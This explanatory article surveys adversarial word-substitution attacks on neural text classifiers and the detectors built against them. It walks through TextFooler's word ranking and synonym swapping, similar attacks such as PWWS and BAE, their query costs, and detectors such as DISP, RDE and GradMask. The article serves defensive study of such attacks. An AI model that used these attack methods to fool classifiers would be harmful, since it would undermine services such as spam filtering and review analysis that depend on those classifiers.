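# What Detectors of Adversarial Text Require: Training Data, Model Access and Queries Compared

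## How adversarial texts are made and what a detector has to work with

A text classifier is a program that sorts pieces of writing into fixed classes, such as positive and negative reviews, spam and legitimate mail, or sport and business news. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. Their well-known weakness is that replacing a few words with near-synonyms may change how the network classifies a text, even when a human still reads it the same way.

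An adversarial example is a text that someone has altered to fool a classifier, which is called the victim model. A text that no attacker has altered is called clean. A detector is a program that inspects each incoming text and flags those it scores as altered. Depending on the detector, this requires examples of earlier attacks, access to the victim model's internals, or many queries to it. These needs arise from how attackers produce the texts.

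### The definition

Write F for the victim model, X for the original text and X_adv for the altered one. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, ask two things of an adversarial example:

F(X_adv) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X_adv, X) ≥ ε

An adversarial text must change the predicted class, and its similarity to the original must not fall below a minimum ε. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022) also requires that the victim model classified the original correctly, because a text misclassified from the start is an ordinary error. The paper replaces the single similarity score with a list of pass-or-fail constraints on the pair of texts.

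The constraints on an adversarial text depend on the attacker's goal. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) sort these constraints into four kinds: the altered text keeps its meaning, stays grammatical, overlaps with the original at the character level, or arouses no suspicion. A plagiarist trying to evade a checker needs good grammar. Someone who uploads a pirated document doesn't need to avoid suspicion, since the readers know about the tampering and don't mind.

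### One attack, step by step

Jin and colleagues built an attack called TextFooler, which has become a standard test for detectors. The attacker only needs to send texts to the victim model and read the predicted class and its confidence score, which is the probability the model assigns to that class. Each such request is called a query. In one example, the victim model correctly classed a line from a film review as negative: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality."

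The attack first ranks the words. It deletes each word w in turn, queries the victim model with what remains, and records how far the confidence in the correct class Y has dropped:

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)

If the deletion alone changes the predicted class, the score also includes the rise in confidence for the new class. Scoring twelve words takes twelve queries, plus one for the intact sentence. The attack then removes function words such as "the" from the list, because replacing them would make the sentence ungrammatical.

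Suppose "contrived" ranks first. TextFooler collects up to 50 of its nearest neighbours in a table of word vectors designed to put synonyms close together, and keeps those with the same part of speech. It puts each candidate into the sentence and uses the Universal Sentence Encoder to measure how close the new sentence is in meaning to the old one. It discards candidates below a minimum similarity and tests the rest on the victim model. If any of them change the predicted class, the attack picks the one closest in meaning and stops. If none do, it keeps the candidate that lowered the model's confidence most and moves on to the next word. In this example, the attack replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", and the victim model classified the review as positive.

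The ranking makes the attack much more effective. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same proportion of words but chose them at random, the accuracy of BERT (a widely used language model, here trained further as a classifier) on film reviews fell only to 68.3%, compared with 11.5% when they used the ranking. With the ranking, the attack needs an average of 166 queries for sentences of about 20 words and 1,134 for reviews of about 215 words.

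The stopping rule also matters for detection. An attack that stops at the first change of class tends to leave its text just across the victim model's decision boundary. In an example from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019), replacing "funny" with "laughable" in a review changed the model's prediction from "positive" with 96.72% confidence to "negative" with 74.78% confidence. But the rule doesn't limit the model's confidence in the new class, so a single swap can produce a far-boundary example, meaning an adversarial example that the victim model misclassifies with high confidence.

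### The other attacks

TF-adj is a version of TextFooler with stricter rules. Morris and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 between swapped words and 0.98 between sentences, and added a grammar checker. Its changes can be tiny. Replacing "film" with "films" was enough to make BERT classify one negative review as positive.

PWWS, Ren and colleagues' method, takes synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. It ranks words by multiplying how much each word affects the prediction by how much its best synonym shifts it, so it must try every synonym of every word before making the first replacement. *Searching for a Search Method*, a 2020 benchmark of attack algorithms, found that this ranking takes far more queries than ranking by deletion. The original PWWS also swaps names of people and places, but the version in the TextAttack library does not. Much of the work on detection uses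 that library, so "PWWS" in detection papers usually means the reduced version.

BAE (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) blanks out a word and replaces it with one of BERT's predictions for the gap; it can also insert new words. BERT-Attack (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) also uses BERT but leaves the word in place while BERT makes its predictions. When "cat" is blanked out of "I like the cat", BERT can't see the original word, and "dog" fits just as well. IGA, the improved genetic algorithm, mutates a sentence repeatedly and favors the versions most likely to change the output. Genetic search takes many queries. In a comparison by Morris and colleagues under TextFooler's constraints, an earlier genetic attack used about 3,226 queries per text, while TextFooler's search used 77, and the genetic attack's success rate was only four points higher.

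DeepWordBug, described in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin et al., 2018), misspells the important words, changing "heart" to "herat" for instance, so that a classifier with a fixed vocabulary treats them as unknown. Spell-checkers work well against this, as *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* (Mosca, Rando-Ramirez et al., 2022) points out, but they don't help when one correctly spelled word replaces another.

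Yoo and colleagues ran four of the word-substitution attacks against BERT classifiers. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and the average number of queries per text.

| Attack | Film reviews (IMDB) | News items (AG-News) | Short review sentences (SST-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 99%, 558 queries | 81%, 334 queries | 96%, 91 queries |
| PWWS | 97%, 1,681 queries | 57%, 362 queries | 87%, 143 queries |
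| BAE | 64%, 455 queries | 14%, 122 queries | 61%, 60 queries |
| TF-adj | 11%, 298 queries | 5%, 56 queries | 5%, 25 queries |

The bottom row casts doubt on how many of TextFooler's successes in the top row are adversarial examples, since an adversarial example has to keep the original meaning. In a test by Jin and colleagues on film reviews, human judges gave the original and altered text the same label 92% of the time. Morris and colleagues got a worse result when they asked the stricter question of whether the changes preserved the meaning. TextFooler averaged 3.28 on a scale where 4 means "agree". In one of its outputs, a "surprisingly romantic ride" had become a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". Judges could also tell TextFooler's altered sentences from real ones 69.2% of the time, compared with 58.8% for TF-adj and 50% for guessing.

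Morris and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument. People may well call two sentences similar because they share most of their words, even if the meaning has changed. So a detector that scores well against TextFooler may partly be detecting bad English, and results on BAE and TF-adj deserve more weight than the low success rates of those attacks suggest.

### Detection and robust training

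A defender can also try to make the victim model harder to fool, which is generally called robust training. Its simplest form adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. The gains are uncertain. Jin and colleagues raised BERT's accuracy under attack from 11.5% to 18.7% on film reviews, but Morris and colleagues found no significant change in a similar experiment. In *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019) instead mapped each cluster of synonyms to a single code before the text reaches the network, so that swapping words within a cluster doesn't change the network's input.

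Robust training aims at the right answer on a tampered text. A detector only has to say that the text is tampered with. Formally it is a function D that gives 1 for "adversarial" and 0 for "clean", and in most cases it computes a suspicion score S(x) and compares it with a threshold τ:

D(x) = 1 if S(x) > τ, otherwise 0

For some purposes, detection alone is enough. Yoo and colleagues give the example of a company that analyses reviews to learn what its customers think. A doctored review reflects the attacker rather than a customer, so even the corrected label would be useless, and the company should discard the review.

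### How to score a detector

If a detector's threshold is set so that it wrongly flags 10 of 100 clean texts, its false positive rate is 10%. If it also flags 80 of 100 adversarial examples at that threshold, its true positive rate is 80%. The true positive rate at a 10% false positive rate is called TPR10.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are adversarial, here 80 out of 90, or 88.9%. Recall is the share of adversarial examples that the detector flags, here 80%. These give an F1 of 84.2%.

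AUC, which needs no threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial example gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean text. Suppose three clean texts score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and three adversarial ones score 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The adversarial text scores higher in eight of the nine pairs of one clean and one adversarial text, so the AUC is 8/9 (about 0.89). A detector that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5.

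When attacks are rare, F1 falls but TPR10 and AUC stay the same. If the same detector, at the same threshold, receives 900 clean texts along with the 100 adversarial ones, false alarms rise to 90, precision drops to 47%, and F1 falls to 59.3%. Yoo and colleagues saw this with their detector on TF-adj, where F1 went from 95.0 to 73.7 when adversarial examples made up about a tenth of the texts, while the other two measures hardly changed. A false positive rate of 10% is convenient for comparing detectors, but few services could tolerate it. With one attack per thousand texts, a detector that catches 80% of attacks at that rate would raise about 125 false alarms for every attack it caught.

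Yoo and colleagues report ordinary true positive rates, although they define the term in words that fit precision. Their values reach 98.9%, whereas precision could not exceed 90.9% with equal numbers of clean and adversarial texts and a false positive rate of 10%. The tests behind these figures leave out failed attacks, which are altered texts that did not change the prediction. When Yoo and colleagues included them, AUC dropped sharply for BAE and TF-adj, the attacks that fail most often.

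### What a detector consumes

*RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists three requirements that keep detectors out of practical use: known adversarial examples to train on, access to the victim model's internals, and many queries. A detector can need more or less of each.

A detector's training data may be clean text, which anyone who runs a classifier has in quantity, or labelled adversarial text, which someone must first produce by attacking the victim model or a similar one. Some detectors learn from labelled adversarial text. Others use it only to tune one or two settings, which takes less of it but still requires the defender to guess about the attack. Setting the threshold requires no adversarial text. To get a false positive rate of 10%, the defender runs the detector on clean texts and picks the score that 10% of them exceed.

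Detectors can have different levels of access to the victim model. At the lowest level, the model returns only a hard label, the predicted class. The next level provides confidence scores, and the one above that provides logits, the raw numbers from which the model computes those scores. In an example from Mosca and colleagues, a hostile film review has logits of 3.44 for "negative" and −3.46 for "positive". Raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results gives a confidence score of 99.9% for "negative". After an attack that changed "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly", the logits were −1.85 and 2.17, which gives 98.2% for "positive". This is a far-boundary example from an attack with the usual stopping rule. Logits add less to confidence scores than they seem to, because the difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two confidence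 scores. A detector that works with these differences can therefore recover them from the scores, provided the service reports every class and doesn't round too much.

The levels of access described so far are black-box, meaning the detector receives only the model's outputs. The higher levels are white-box. One gives the detector hidden features, the numbers that the network computes in its inner layers on the way to an answer. Another gives it gradients, which show how strongly the output would respond to a small change in each part of the input. At the highest level, the defender can change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and so rebuild the victim model to help with detection. A defender's level of access depends mainly on who runs the model.

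Attackers can have the same levels of model access as detectors, but seeing only the predicted label is enough for an attack. The attack in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) starts by swapping random words for synonyms until the label changes, then restores original words as long as the label stays wrong. Hiding a service's confidence scores therefore keeps them from outside detectors without preventing attacks.

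A detector can need queries both once, during set-up, and again for every text it checks. The detector of Mosca and colleagues needs them at both stages. Its training required 3,000 texts, half of them adversarial examples made with PWWS from film reviews. At the 1,681 queries per text in the table above, producing that half would take roughly 2.5 million queries, so a detector that needs adversarial data often needs queries to produce it. In use, the detector queries the victim model once for each word of the input, which comes to more than 200 queries for a typical film review. Other detectors need less. The detector of Yoo and colleagues, which requires white-box access, takes about 25 seconds to fit. RTD-Guard, the detector of Zhu and colleagues, uses two queries per input regardless of length, and one of those is the prediction the service makes anyway.

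## Detectors trained on labelled adversarial examples

The most direct way to build a detector is to make adversarial examples, mix them with clean texts, and train a classifier to tell the two apart. DISP, ADFAR and TextShield all work this way, but DISP examines each word in its context, ADFAR uses the victim model's internal representation of the text, and TextShield measures how strongly each word affects the victim model's prediction. All three also try to undo the attack so that the victim model can still classify the text correctly.

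### DISP

*Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) presents DISP, a detector designed to protect a classifier without retraining it. DISP edits a text before it reaches the victim model. The detector works on tokens, the words and word fragments into which BERT splits a text.

The first component, the discriminator, decides for each token whether someone has altered it. A copy of BERT turns token i into a list of 768 numbers, T_i, which reflects the neighbouring tokens as well as the token itself. For each class c ("original" or "altered"), the discriminator computes a logit

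y_i(c) = w_c · T_i + b_c

and picks the class with the higher value. Training sets the weights w_c and b_c.

Zhou and colleagues made their training data by randomly changing ordinary text, sampling new character-level and word-level changes in each pass through the training set. Each change inserts a character, deletes one, swaps two neighbouring characters, or replaces a word with either a random word or one of its ten nearest neighbours in a table of word vectors. In "Old-form moviemaking at its best", for instance, "best" can become "beast", "bets", "aggrandize" or "way". No one has to label the data by hand, because the program that alters the tokens can record which ones it altered.

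DISP's second component repairs the flagged tokens. It hides a flagged token, and another copy of BERT predicts the missing token's word vector from the two tokens on either side. DISP then inserts the word whose vector is nearest to the prediction. This component trains only on clean text, where it learns to predict the vectors of known words.

For the test, Zhou and colleagues made 50 altered versions of each text and chose one that changed the victim model's prediction. If none did, they chose the version that left the model least confident. They describe this search only for test texts, so the training data apparently required no queries to the victim model. The table gives the discriminator's F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for finding the altered tokens.

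| Change | Short review sentences (SST-2) | Film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted character | 0.928 | 0.652 |
| Deleted character | 0.891 | 0.612 |
| Swapped characters | 0.910 | 0.639 |
| Random word | 0.733 | 0.445 |
| Neighbouring word vector | 0.515 | 0.204 |
| All changes | 0.795 | 0.511 |

DISP is worst at detecting replacement by a neighbouring word, which is the closest of these changes to a word-substitution attack. This is a serious weakness that the overall scores don't show. On IMDb, about four in five of the tokens it flagged for this change were unaltered, and it missed about four in five of the altered ones. Zhou and colleagues point out that a random word is easier to spot because it usually lies much further from the original in the vector space.

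Repair worked better than these scores suggest. It raised the victim model's accuracy under attack from 63.5% to 80.8% on SST-2, and from 85.7% to 93.1% on IMDb. The IMDb attacks had done little damage, since accuracy without an attack was 94.3%. A wrong repair probably matters little in a 260-word review, but it can do harm in a short sentence. DISP once replaced a misspelled "funny" with "silly", and the victim model then classed a positive review as negative.

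The defender doesn't need the victim model's own training texts. When Zhou and colleagues trained DISP on IMDb and used it on SST-2, accuracy under attack was 80.1%, almost as high as with SST-2 training data. Both datasets consist of film reviews, however, so this was an easy transfer.

A defender can flag a whole text if DISP flags any of its tokens, but this rule produces more false alarms on longer texts. If the discriminator wrongly flagged one clean token in 200, independently of the others, it would flag about 10% of clean 20-token sentences. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, tested DISP on whole texts and got F1 scores between 67.7 and 89.0. Against PWWS on IMDb, DISP caught 66.2% of adversarial examples at a false positive rate of 9.4%.

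### ADFAR

DISP's two extra copies of BERT triple the number of parameters from 110 million to 330 million. Bao, Wang and Zhao (2021), in *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice*, avoided this by building the detector into the victim model. BERT summarises each text in a vector h, from which the victim model computes its prediction. Their system, ADFAR, adds a second output layer that reads the same vector:

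P(adversarial) = softmax(W_d h + b_d)

Softmax is the conversion of logits into probabilities described earlier, and training sets W_d and b_d.

To get training data, Bao and colleagues ran TextFooler on the victim model's training set and added the adversarial examples to the original texts. They then made a second copy of this enlarged set in which they randomly replaced about a quarter of the words with common synonyms. The classification layer learns from both copies, whereas the detection layer learns only from the first. Training minimises the sum of the two layers' errors:

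Loss = Loss_classification + Loss_detection

This changes the weights of the shared BERT model, so the defender needs the highest level of access to the victim model.

If ADFAR flags a text as adversarial, it replaces about 30% of the words with randomly chosen common synonyms, starting with rare words, and classifies the result. Otherwise, the victim model's prediction stands. Attacks tend to introduce rare words, so the replacements often remove the harmful change. The random choice of synonyms also makes it harder for an attacker to find a replacement that reliably works.

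Bao and colleagues tested detection on 500 clean and 500 adversarial texts from each of two datasets. ADFAR's F1 was 86.9 on MR, another set of short film-review sentences, and 88.9 on SST-2. Given the equal numbers of clean and adversarial texts, its precision and recall imply false positive rates of about 9% on MR and 12% on SST-2.

ADFAR's advantage over DISP is less certain. On MR, DISP detected 92% of adversarial examples and ADFAR 84%, but DISP's precision was only 68%, compared with 90.1% for ADFAR. This implies that DISP wrongly flagged about 43% of the clean sentences. Mozes and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of only 11.9% for DISP on SST-2, which has similar sentences, so the two groups probably ran DISP differently. The adversarial examples also seem to have come from TextFooler, an attack used to train ADFAR but not DISP.

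ADFAR uses its detector mainly to protect clean texts from unnecessary changes. On SST-2, replacing words in every text gave 82.6% accuracy under attack but reduced accuracy on clean texts from 93.1% to 90.6%. Adding the detector raised clean accuracy to 92.3%, but accuracy under attack fell to 73.8% because any adversarial example the detector missed went through unchanged.

### TextShield

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TextShield*, trained a detector on saliency, a measure of how much each word influences a prediction. In its simplest form, the saliency of word i is the gradient of the victim model's confidence in the predicted class y with respect to the word's vector w_i:

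r_i = ∂F_y(X) / ∂w_i

The gradient has one number for each component of the word vector. TextShield averages them and drops the sign, which leaves a single score per word.

Shen and colleagues argue for this measure by considering an attack that follows gradients. Such an attack changes each word vector in proportion to the gradient of its loss L, the quantity it tries to minimise. By the chain rule,

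∂L/∂w_i = (∂L/∂F_y) × r_i

The first factor is the same for every word, so the attack changes the most salient words most. TextFooler and PWWS have no access to gradients, and they replace whole words instead of shifting vectors. But they rank words by their effect on the prediction, so saliency would plausibly reveal these attacks too, though this argument doesn't prove it.

TextShield computes saliency in four ways. The first uses the plain gradient, and the second, guided backpropagation, keeps only positive gradients. Layerwise relevance propagation compares the input with a neutral reference input. Integrated gradients add up the gradients as a word's vector increases from zero to its actual value. Each method's scores go to a separate LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence one item at a time. A small network then combines the four outputs and classifies the text as adversarial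 or not. In a test on news items, removing any one of the four methods lowered accuracy on adversarial examples by 2.5 to 8.9 percentage points.

To train their detector, Shen and colleagues collected 2,000 successful adversarial examples per class and an equal number of clean texts. For a task with two classes, this meant 4,000 adversarial and 4,000 clean texts. They used 70% of these for training, 20% for choosing the best version of the detector and 10% for testing. Using more than 2,000 examples per class brought almost no improvement. The examples came from TextFooler, PWWS and two genetic attacks. They excluded the attack used in the evaluation from the training set, except in an additional test on BERT-Attack, where the training data included examples of that attack.

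TextShield's detection F1 ranged from 89.9 to 97.5, on average 3.74 points above the best competing detector. That competitor was usually WDR, by Mosca and colleagues, which was trained on 3,000 texts and a single attack. Shen and colleagues took WDR's scores from its original paper instead of retraining it on their own data. Some of TextShield's lead may therefore come from more varied training examples rather than from saliency.

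After flagging a text, TextShield replaces the text's most salient words with their most common synonyms. This raised BERT's accuracy on film reviews attacked with TextFooler from 28.0% to 86.5%, but lowered its accuracy on clean reviews from 92.3% to 88.3%.

### What the training data cost

Training TextShield's detector takes about an hour on one graphics card, but producing the adversarial examples can take far longer. Yoo and colleagues report that their slowest attack, TF-adj, took 44 hours for 5,000 IMDb examples. They don't specify whether the 5,000 were attempts or successes, but attempts are more likely. TF-adj succeeds on only 11% of IMDb reviews, so 5,000 successes would require about 45,000 reviews, and the test set they attacked has 25,000. If the 5,000 were attempts, the 44 hours yielded roughly 550 adversarial examples, or about one every five minutes.

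Failed attempts also use queries, so the average number of queries needed to get one usable example is the average number per attempt divided by the success rate. The approximate query counts below apply this calculation to Yoo and colleagues' figures for BERT.

| Attack | Queries per success, IMDb | Queries per success, AG-News | Queries per success, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 564 | 412 | 95 |
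| PWWS | 1,733 | 635 | 164 |
| BAE | 711 | 871 | 98 |
| TF-adj | 2,709 | 1,120 | 500 |

TF-adj uses few queries per attempt but needs the most queries to produce a given amount of training data on all three datasets. At these rates, generating the 4,000 adversarial film reviews for a detector like TextShield would take about 2.3 million queries with TextFooler and 6.9 million with PWWS. ADFAR's approach of running TextFooler on all 25,000 IMDb training reviews would take about 14 million queries.

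A defender can also have too little text to generate enough adversarial examples for training a supervised detector. On SST-2, TF-adj produced only about 80 adversarial examples from 1,700 sentences, too few for Yoo and colleagues to include in their tests. The attacks with the strictest rules for preserving meaning produce the fewest training examples.

Some of the examples may also have the wrong label. Shen and colleagues checked 200 adversarial sentences and found that 93.0% to 96.4% kept their original class, depending on the attack. Yin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ADDMU*, found a much larger problem with BAE on SST-2. Human judges said that the sentiment had reversed in 13.6% of the examples the ADDMU detector caught and in 59.7% of those it missed. In one, BAE had changed "a bright sheen" to "a bad sheen". The victim model's new answer is correct in such cases, and a detector trained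 on them learns to flag ordinary sentences.

### The scale of data needs

Yoo and colleagues classify detectors by whether they need adversarial examples for training and whether they need them for validation, when a developer chooses settings. This two-part classification is more informative than a single yes or no, but the number of examples needed varies greatly within each category.

| Detector | Adversarial data | Purpose |
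|---|---|---|
| RDE | None; it uses 8,000 clean texts | None |
| FGWS | Attacks on about 900 to 1,000 validation texts | Choosing one setting |
| ADDMU | Attacks on the validation set | Choosing several settings |
| WDR | 1,500 adversarial examples | Training the detector |
| TextShield | 2,000 adversarial examples per class | Training the detector |
| ADFAR | TextFooler examples made from the training set | Retraining the victim model with a detector |
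| DISP | New random changes in every training pass | Training the discriminator |

RDE, a detector by Yoo and colleagues, learns how the victim model represents clean texts and flags any text whose representation doesn't fit. It needs no adversarial examples, but it does require white-box access.

These detectors differ in how their examples are obtained as well as in how many they need. DISP needs a large amount of altered text, but a program can produce it without querying the victim model. Someone has to attack the victim model to get the much smaller amount that FGWS needs.

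FGWS, the detector of Mozes and colleagues, replaces rare words with common synonyms and measures how far the victim model's confidence falls. Its main setting is how rare a word must be to be replaced. To choose this setting, Mozes and colleagues attacked their validation texts with PRIORITIZED and compared eleven values. PRIORITIZED is a simple attack that picks words at random but chooses the synonym that changes the model's confidence most. They explicitly assume that the defender has this attack. They set the threshold for flagging a text using only clean texts.

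### Hidden tuning data

Yin and colleagues describe ADDMU as "unsupervised" because they didn't train it on adversarial examples. But they did use adversarial examples, made by attacking the validation set, to choose its settings, such as how many times it runs the victim model on each text. "Training-free" means that a detector needs no weight updates, so a detector described that way could also have been tuned on adversarial examples.

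Tuning is a weaker form of learning than training. Choosing among eleven values leaves little room to overfit to one attack, whereas an LSTM has thousands of weights. On IMDb, FGWS tuned on PRIORITIZED had an F1 of 91.4 against that attack, and still scored 85.4 against a genetic attack and 82.3 against PWWS.

Tuning can distort comparisons between detectors. Mozes and colleagues used one attack to tune FGWS for all their tests. When Yoo and colleagues compared FGWS with RDE, they tuned it separately on held-out examples of each attack. Zhu and colleagues similarly adjusted GradMask, which masks the words with the largest gradients. They masked two words for TF-adj and one for the other attacks, because this gave the best results. A real defender couldn't tune for each attack this way without knowing in advance which one was coming. In both comparisons the tuning helped a competitor of the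 proposed detector, so it can't explain the proposed detector's lead.

Zhu and colleagues' own detector, RTD-Guard, masks the five most suspicious tokens and flags the text if the victim model's confidence then changes by more than 0.3 (a squared change of more than 0.09). They say they set this threshold on a validation set, but not whether the set contained adversarial examples. Clean texts would have been enough to set it. Using adversarial examples could have affected F1, but not AUC or TPR10.

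The number of masked tokens affects all three measures. Zhu and colleagues compared several values on adversarial examples but don't explain why they chose five. The choice probably matters little, since performance stayed stable or improved as they masked more tokens.

RTD-Guard also benefits from labelled data that someone else produced. It uses ELECTRA, a published language model whose developers trained it to recognise tokens that another model had replaced, typically after masking about 15% of each text. The labels, "original" and "replaced", closely resemble the ones DISP learns from. The defender does not need to repeat this training, which used general text and did not involve attacking a victim model.

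## Detectors that read hidden features or gradients

A defender with white-box access can read the victim model's hidden features and gradients as well as its outputs. Feature-based detectors check whether a text's features are close to where those of clean texts in the predicted class usually lie. Gradient-based detectors mostly test how easily the prediction would change, since adversarial examples often lie just across the decision boundary.

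### MLE and the trouble with 768 dimensions

Feature-based detection came to text from image recognition. In 2018, Kimin Lee and colleagues built an image detector that represents each class as a cloud of points. Yoo and colleagues applied the method to text, calling it maximum likelihood estimation (MLE).

BERT's last hidden layer summarises each text as a list z of 768 numbers. To fit MLE, the defender runs clean training texts through the victim model. For each class k, the defender then computes the average μ_k of these lists and their covariance matrix Σ_k, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. If the features follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the density of class k at z is proportional to

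exp(−½ (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ_k⁻¹ (z − μ_k))

For a new text, the detector computes the density at z of the class that the victim model predicted. The lower the density, the more suspicious the text. If an attack has made the model classify a negative review as positive, MLE compares the review with genuinely positive ones, and it should look unlike them. Lee and colleagues also trained a small classifier on these scores. Yoo and colleagues left out the classifier because training it would have required adversarial examples.

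The weak point is the inverse matrix Σ_k⁻¹. It divides the squared deviation in each direction by the variance in that direction, so the exponent measures distance in standard deviations. Yoo and colleagues found directions in which the features of BERT and RoBERTa (a variant of BERT trained on more text) hardly vary, with a variance of about 10⁻¹² and so a standard deviation of about one millionth. A meaningless deviation of 0.00001 in such a direction counts as about ten standard deviations and can outweigh the differences that matter. Statisticians call a matrix ill-conditioned when its variances differ this much between directions.

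The defender also has to estimate many parameters from limited data. A 768 × 768 covariance matrix has 295,296 distinct entries, and Yoo and colleagues used 8,000 training texts for all classes together. In a simulation, they drew 16,384 points from a known Gaussian in 768 dimensions, and their estimate of the mean was still off by about one part in a thousand. By their calculation, the ill-conditioned matrix could inflate an error of that size to around 10⁹. This is an upper limit, since the mean of a feature that barely varies is easy to estimate. But MLE does perform erratically. Against TextFooler on Yelp restaurant reviews, its AUC was 96.3 with RoBERTa as the victim model and only 66.5 with BERT.

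Training data also contains outliers, which lie far from the rest of their class or, in a few cases, among the texts of another class. They pull the mean toward themselves and inflate the covariance, which makes unusual texts look more normal than they are.

### RDE

RDE, short for robust density estimation, treats both problems with established statistical methods. It deals with the near-constant directions through kernel principal component analysis (kernel PCA). Ordinary PCA keeps the directions in which the data vary most and drops the rest. The kernel version starts from the similarity between each pair of texts,

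k(z, z′) = exp(−γ ‖z − z′‖²)

where γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. This lets it capture curved patterns that ordinary PCA misses. RDE keeps the 100 strongest components. The curved patterns matter: on film reviews attacked with PWWS, switching from ordinary to kernel PCA raised TPR10 from 77.9% to 86.9%.

RDE uses the Minimum Covariance Determinant (MCD) to limit the influence of outliers. The determinant of a covariance matrix grows with the volume of the cloud of points it describes. MCD looks for the subset of training texts whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant and computes the mean and covariance from that subset alone. With 4,000 texts in a class, the default setting keeps about 51% of them. There are too many subsets to try every one, so an iterative algorithm searches for a good one.

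The table gives TPR10 in percent with BERT as the victim model. FGWS, the word-frequency detector of Mozes and colleagues, is there for comparison.

| Attack and dataset | MLE | RDE without MCD | RDE | FGWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, IMDB | 86.3 | 96.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| TextFooler, AG-News | 77.8 | 96.2 | 95.8 | 82.4 |
| TextFooler, SST-2 | 33.3 | 61.3 | 66.1 | 60.8 |
| PWWS, IMDB | 75.7 | 86.9 | 87.8 | 88.2 |
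| PWWS, AG-News | 70.4 | 89.8 | 88.7 | 91.0 |
| PWWS, SST-2 | 23.2 | 46.6 | 54.3 | 79.9 |
| BAE, IMDB | 81.8 | 92.5 | 93.8 | 62.1 |
| BAE, AG-News | 72.7 | 93.2 | 96.6 | 64.3 |
| BAE, SST-2 | 32.6 | 45.4 | 48.0 | 34.7 |

Kernel PCA accounts for most of the improvement over MLE. Across four datasets, four attacks and two victim models, RDE had the best AUC in 29 of 30 combinations. The exception was PWWS on SST-2 with BERT, where FGWS scored 86.7 and RDE 86.6. In that case, FGWS caught far more of the adversarial examples at a 10% false positive rate, 79.9% compared with 54.3% for RDE.

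RDE is generally much weaker on SST-2. Yoo and colleagues suggest that this is because the texts are short, with a median length of 16 words compared with 161 on IMDB. The other detectors they tested also did worse on SST-2, so these detectors are unlikely to work as well in a service that classifies single sentences as they do on long reviews.

To check a text, RDE runs the victim model once and reads its last hidden layer and predicted class. Fitting RDE also requires clean texts from the model's training set, which a company that bought the finished model may not have.

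### Density near the edge of clean text

Density estimation assumes that adversarial examples lie outside the region that clean texts occupy. Bao, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *CASN*, question this, citing research suggesting that adversarial examples lie very close to clean data. If so, the two groups overlap and a density score can't separate them. In their tests, RDE's AUC against TF-adj on AG-News was 67.0, compared with 97.5 in Yoo and colleagues' tests.

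The choice of test texts probably explains most of that gap. Bao and colleagues included failed attacks, and TF-adj fails on about 95% of AG-News texts, so the victim model still classified most of their "adversarial" texts correctly. RDE's low score shows that it can't recognise failed attacks of this kind, but is little evidence of how well it detects successful ones.

CASN, their own detector, trains a network to remove artificial noise from the features of clean texts. It then measures how much the network changes a new text's features when denoising them, on the theory that adversarial examples will change more. Bao and colleagues report 99.8% accuracy against BAE on AG-News, again with failed attacks included. This is hard to believe, because BAE fails on 86% of AG-News texts, and Yoo and colleagues observe that some failed attempts are almost identical to clean text. The attacked and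 clean texts may have differed in some way unrelated to the attack.

Access to hidden features doesn't always remove the need for labelled attacks. Liu, Dras and Zhang (2022), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples Based on Distributional Characteristics of Data Representations*, built two detectors that need both. One uses local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), a measure of how a text's nearest neighbours are spaced:

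LID(x) = −[ (1/k) Σ log(r_i / r_k) ]⁻¹

Here r_i is the distance to the i-th of the k nearest neighbours. Tightly packed neighbours give a low value. The detector computes this value for each of BERT's 12 layers and passes the 12 values to a classifier trained on clean and adversarial texts. The other detector, MDRE, uses the feature spaces of several language models. In each space, it measures the distance from a text to the nearest training text with the same predicted class, and a trained classifier combines the distances.

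### Masking the words with large gradients

Gradient-based detectors use the gradient of a loss with respect to each word's vector. The loss is low when the victim model is confident in a given label. The defender doesn't know a text's true label, so the defender uses the label the victim model predicted. A single backward pass gives the gradients for every word.

GradMask, which Moon and colleagues published in 2022, replaces the words that have the largest gradients with BERT's mask token, all at the same time. It then runs the victim model again and measures how far the confidence in the original prediction has fallen:

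S(X) = F_y(X) − F_y(X with the top words masked)

If a wrong prediction depends on a few substituted words, hiding those words should change it. In *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested GradMask, which relies on this effect, on TextFooler attacks against AG-News classifiers. Its F1 was 96.9 when the victim model was BERT but 80.3 when it was a convolutional network, an older and simpler design. They attribute the difference to the convolutional network's more moderate confidence scores, which change less when words are hidden.

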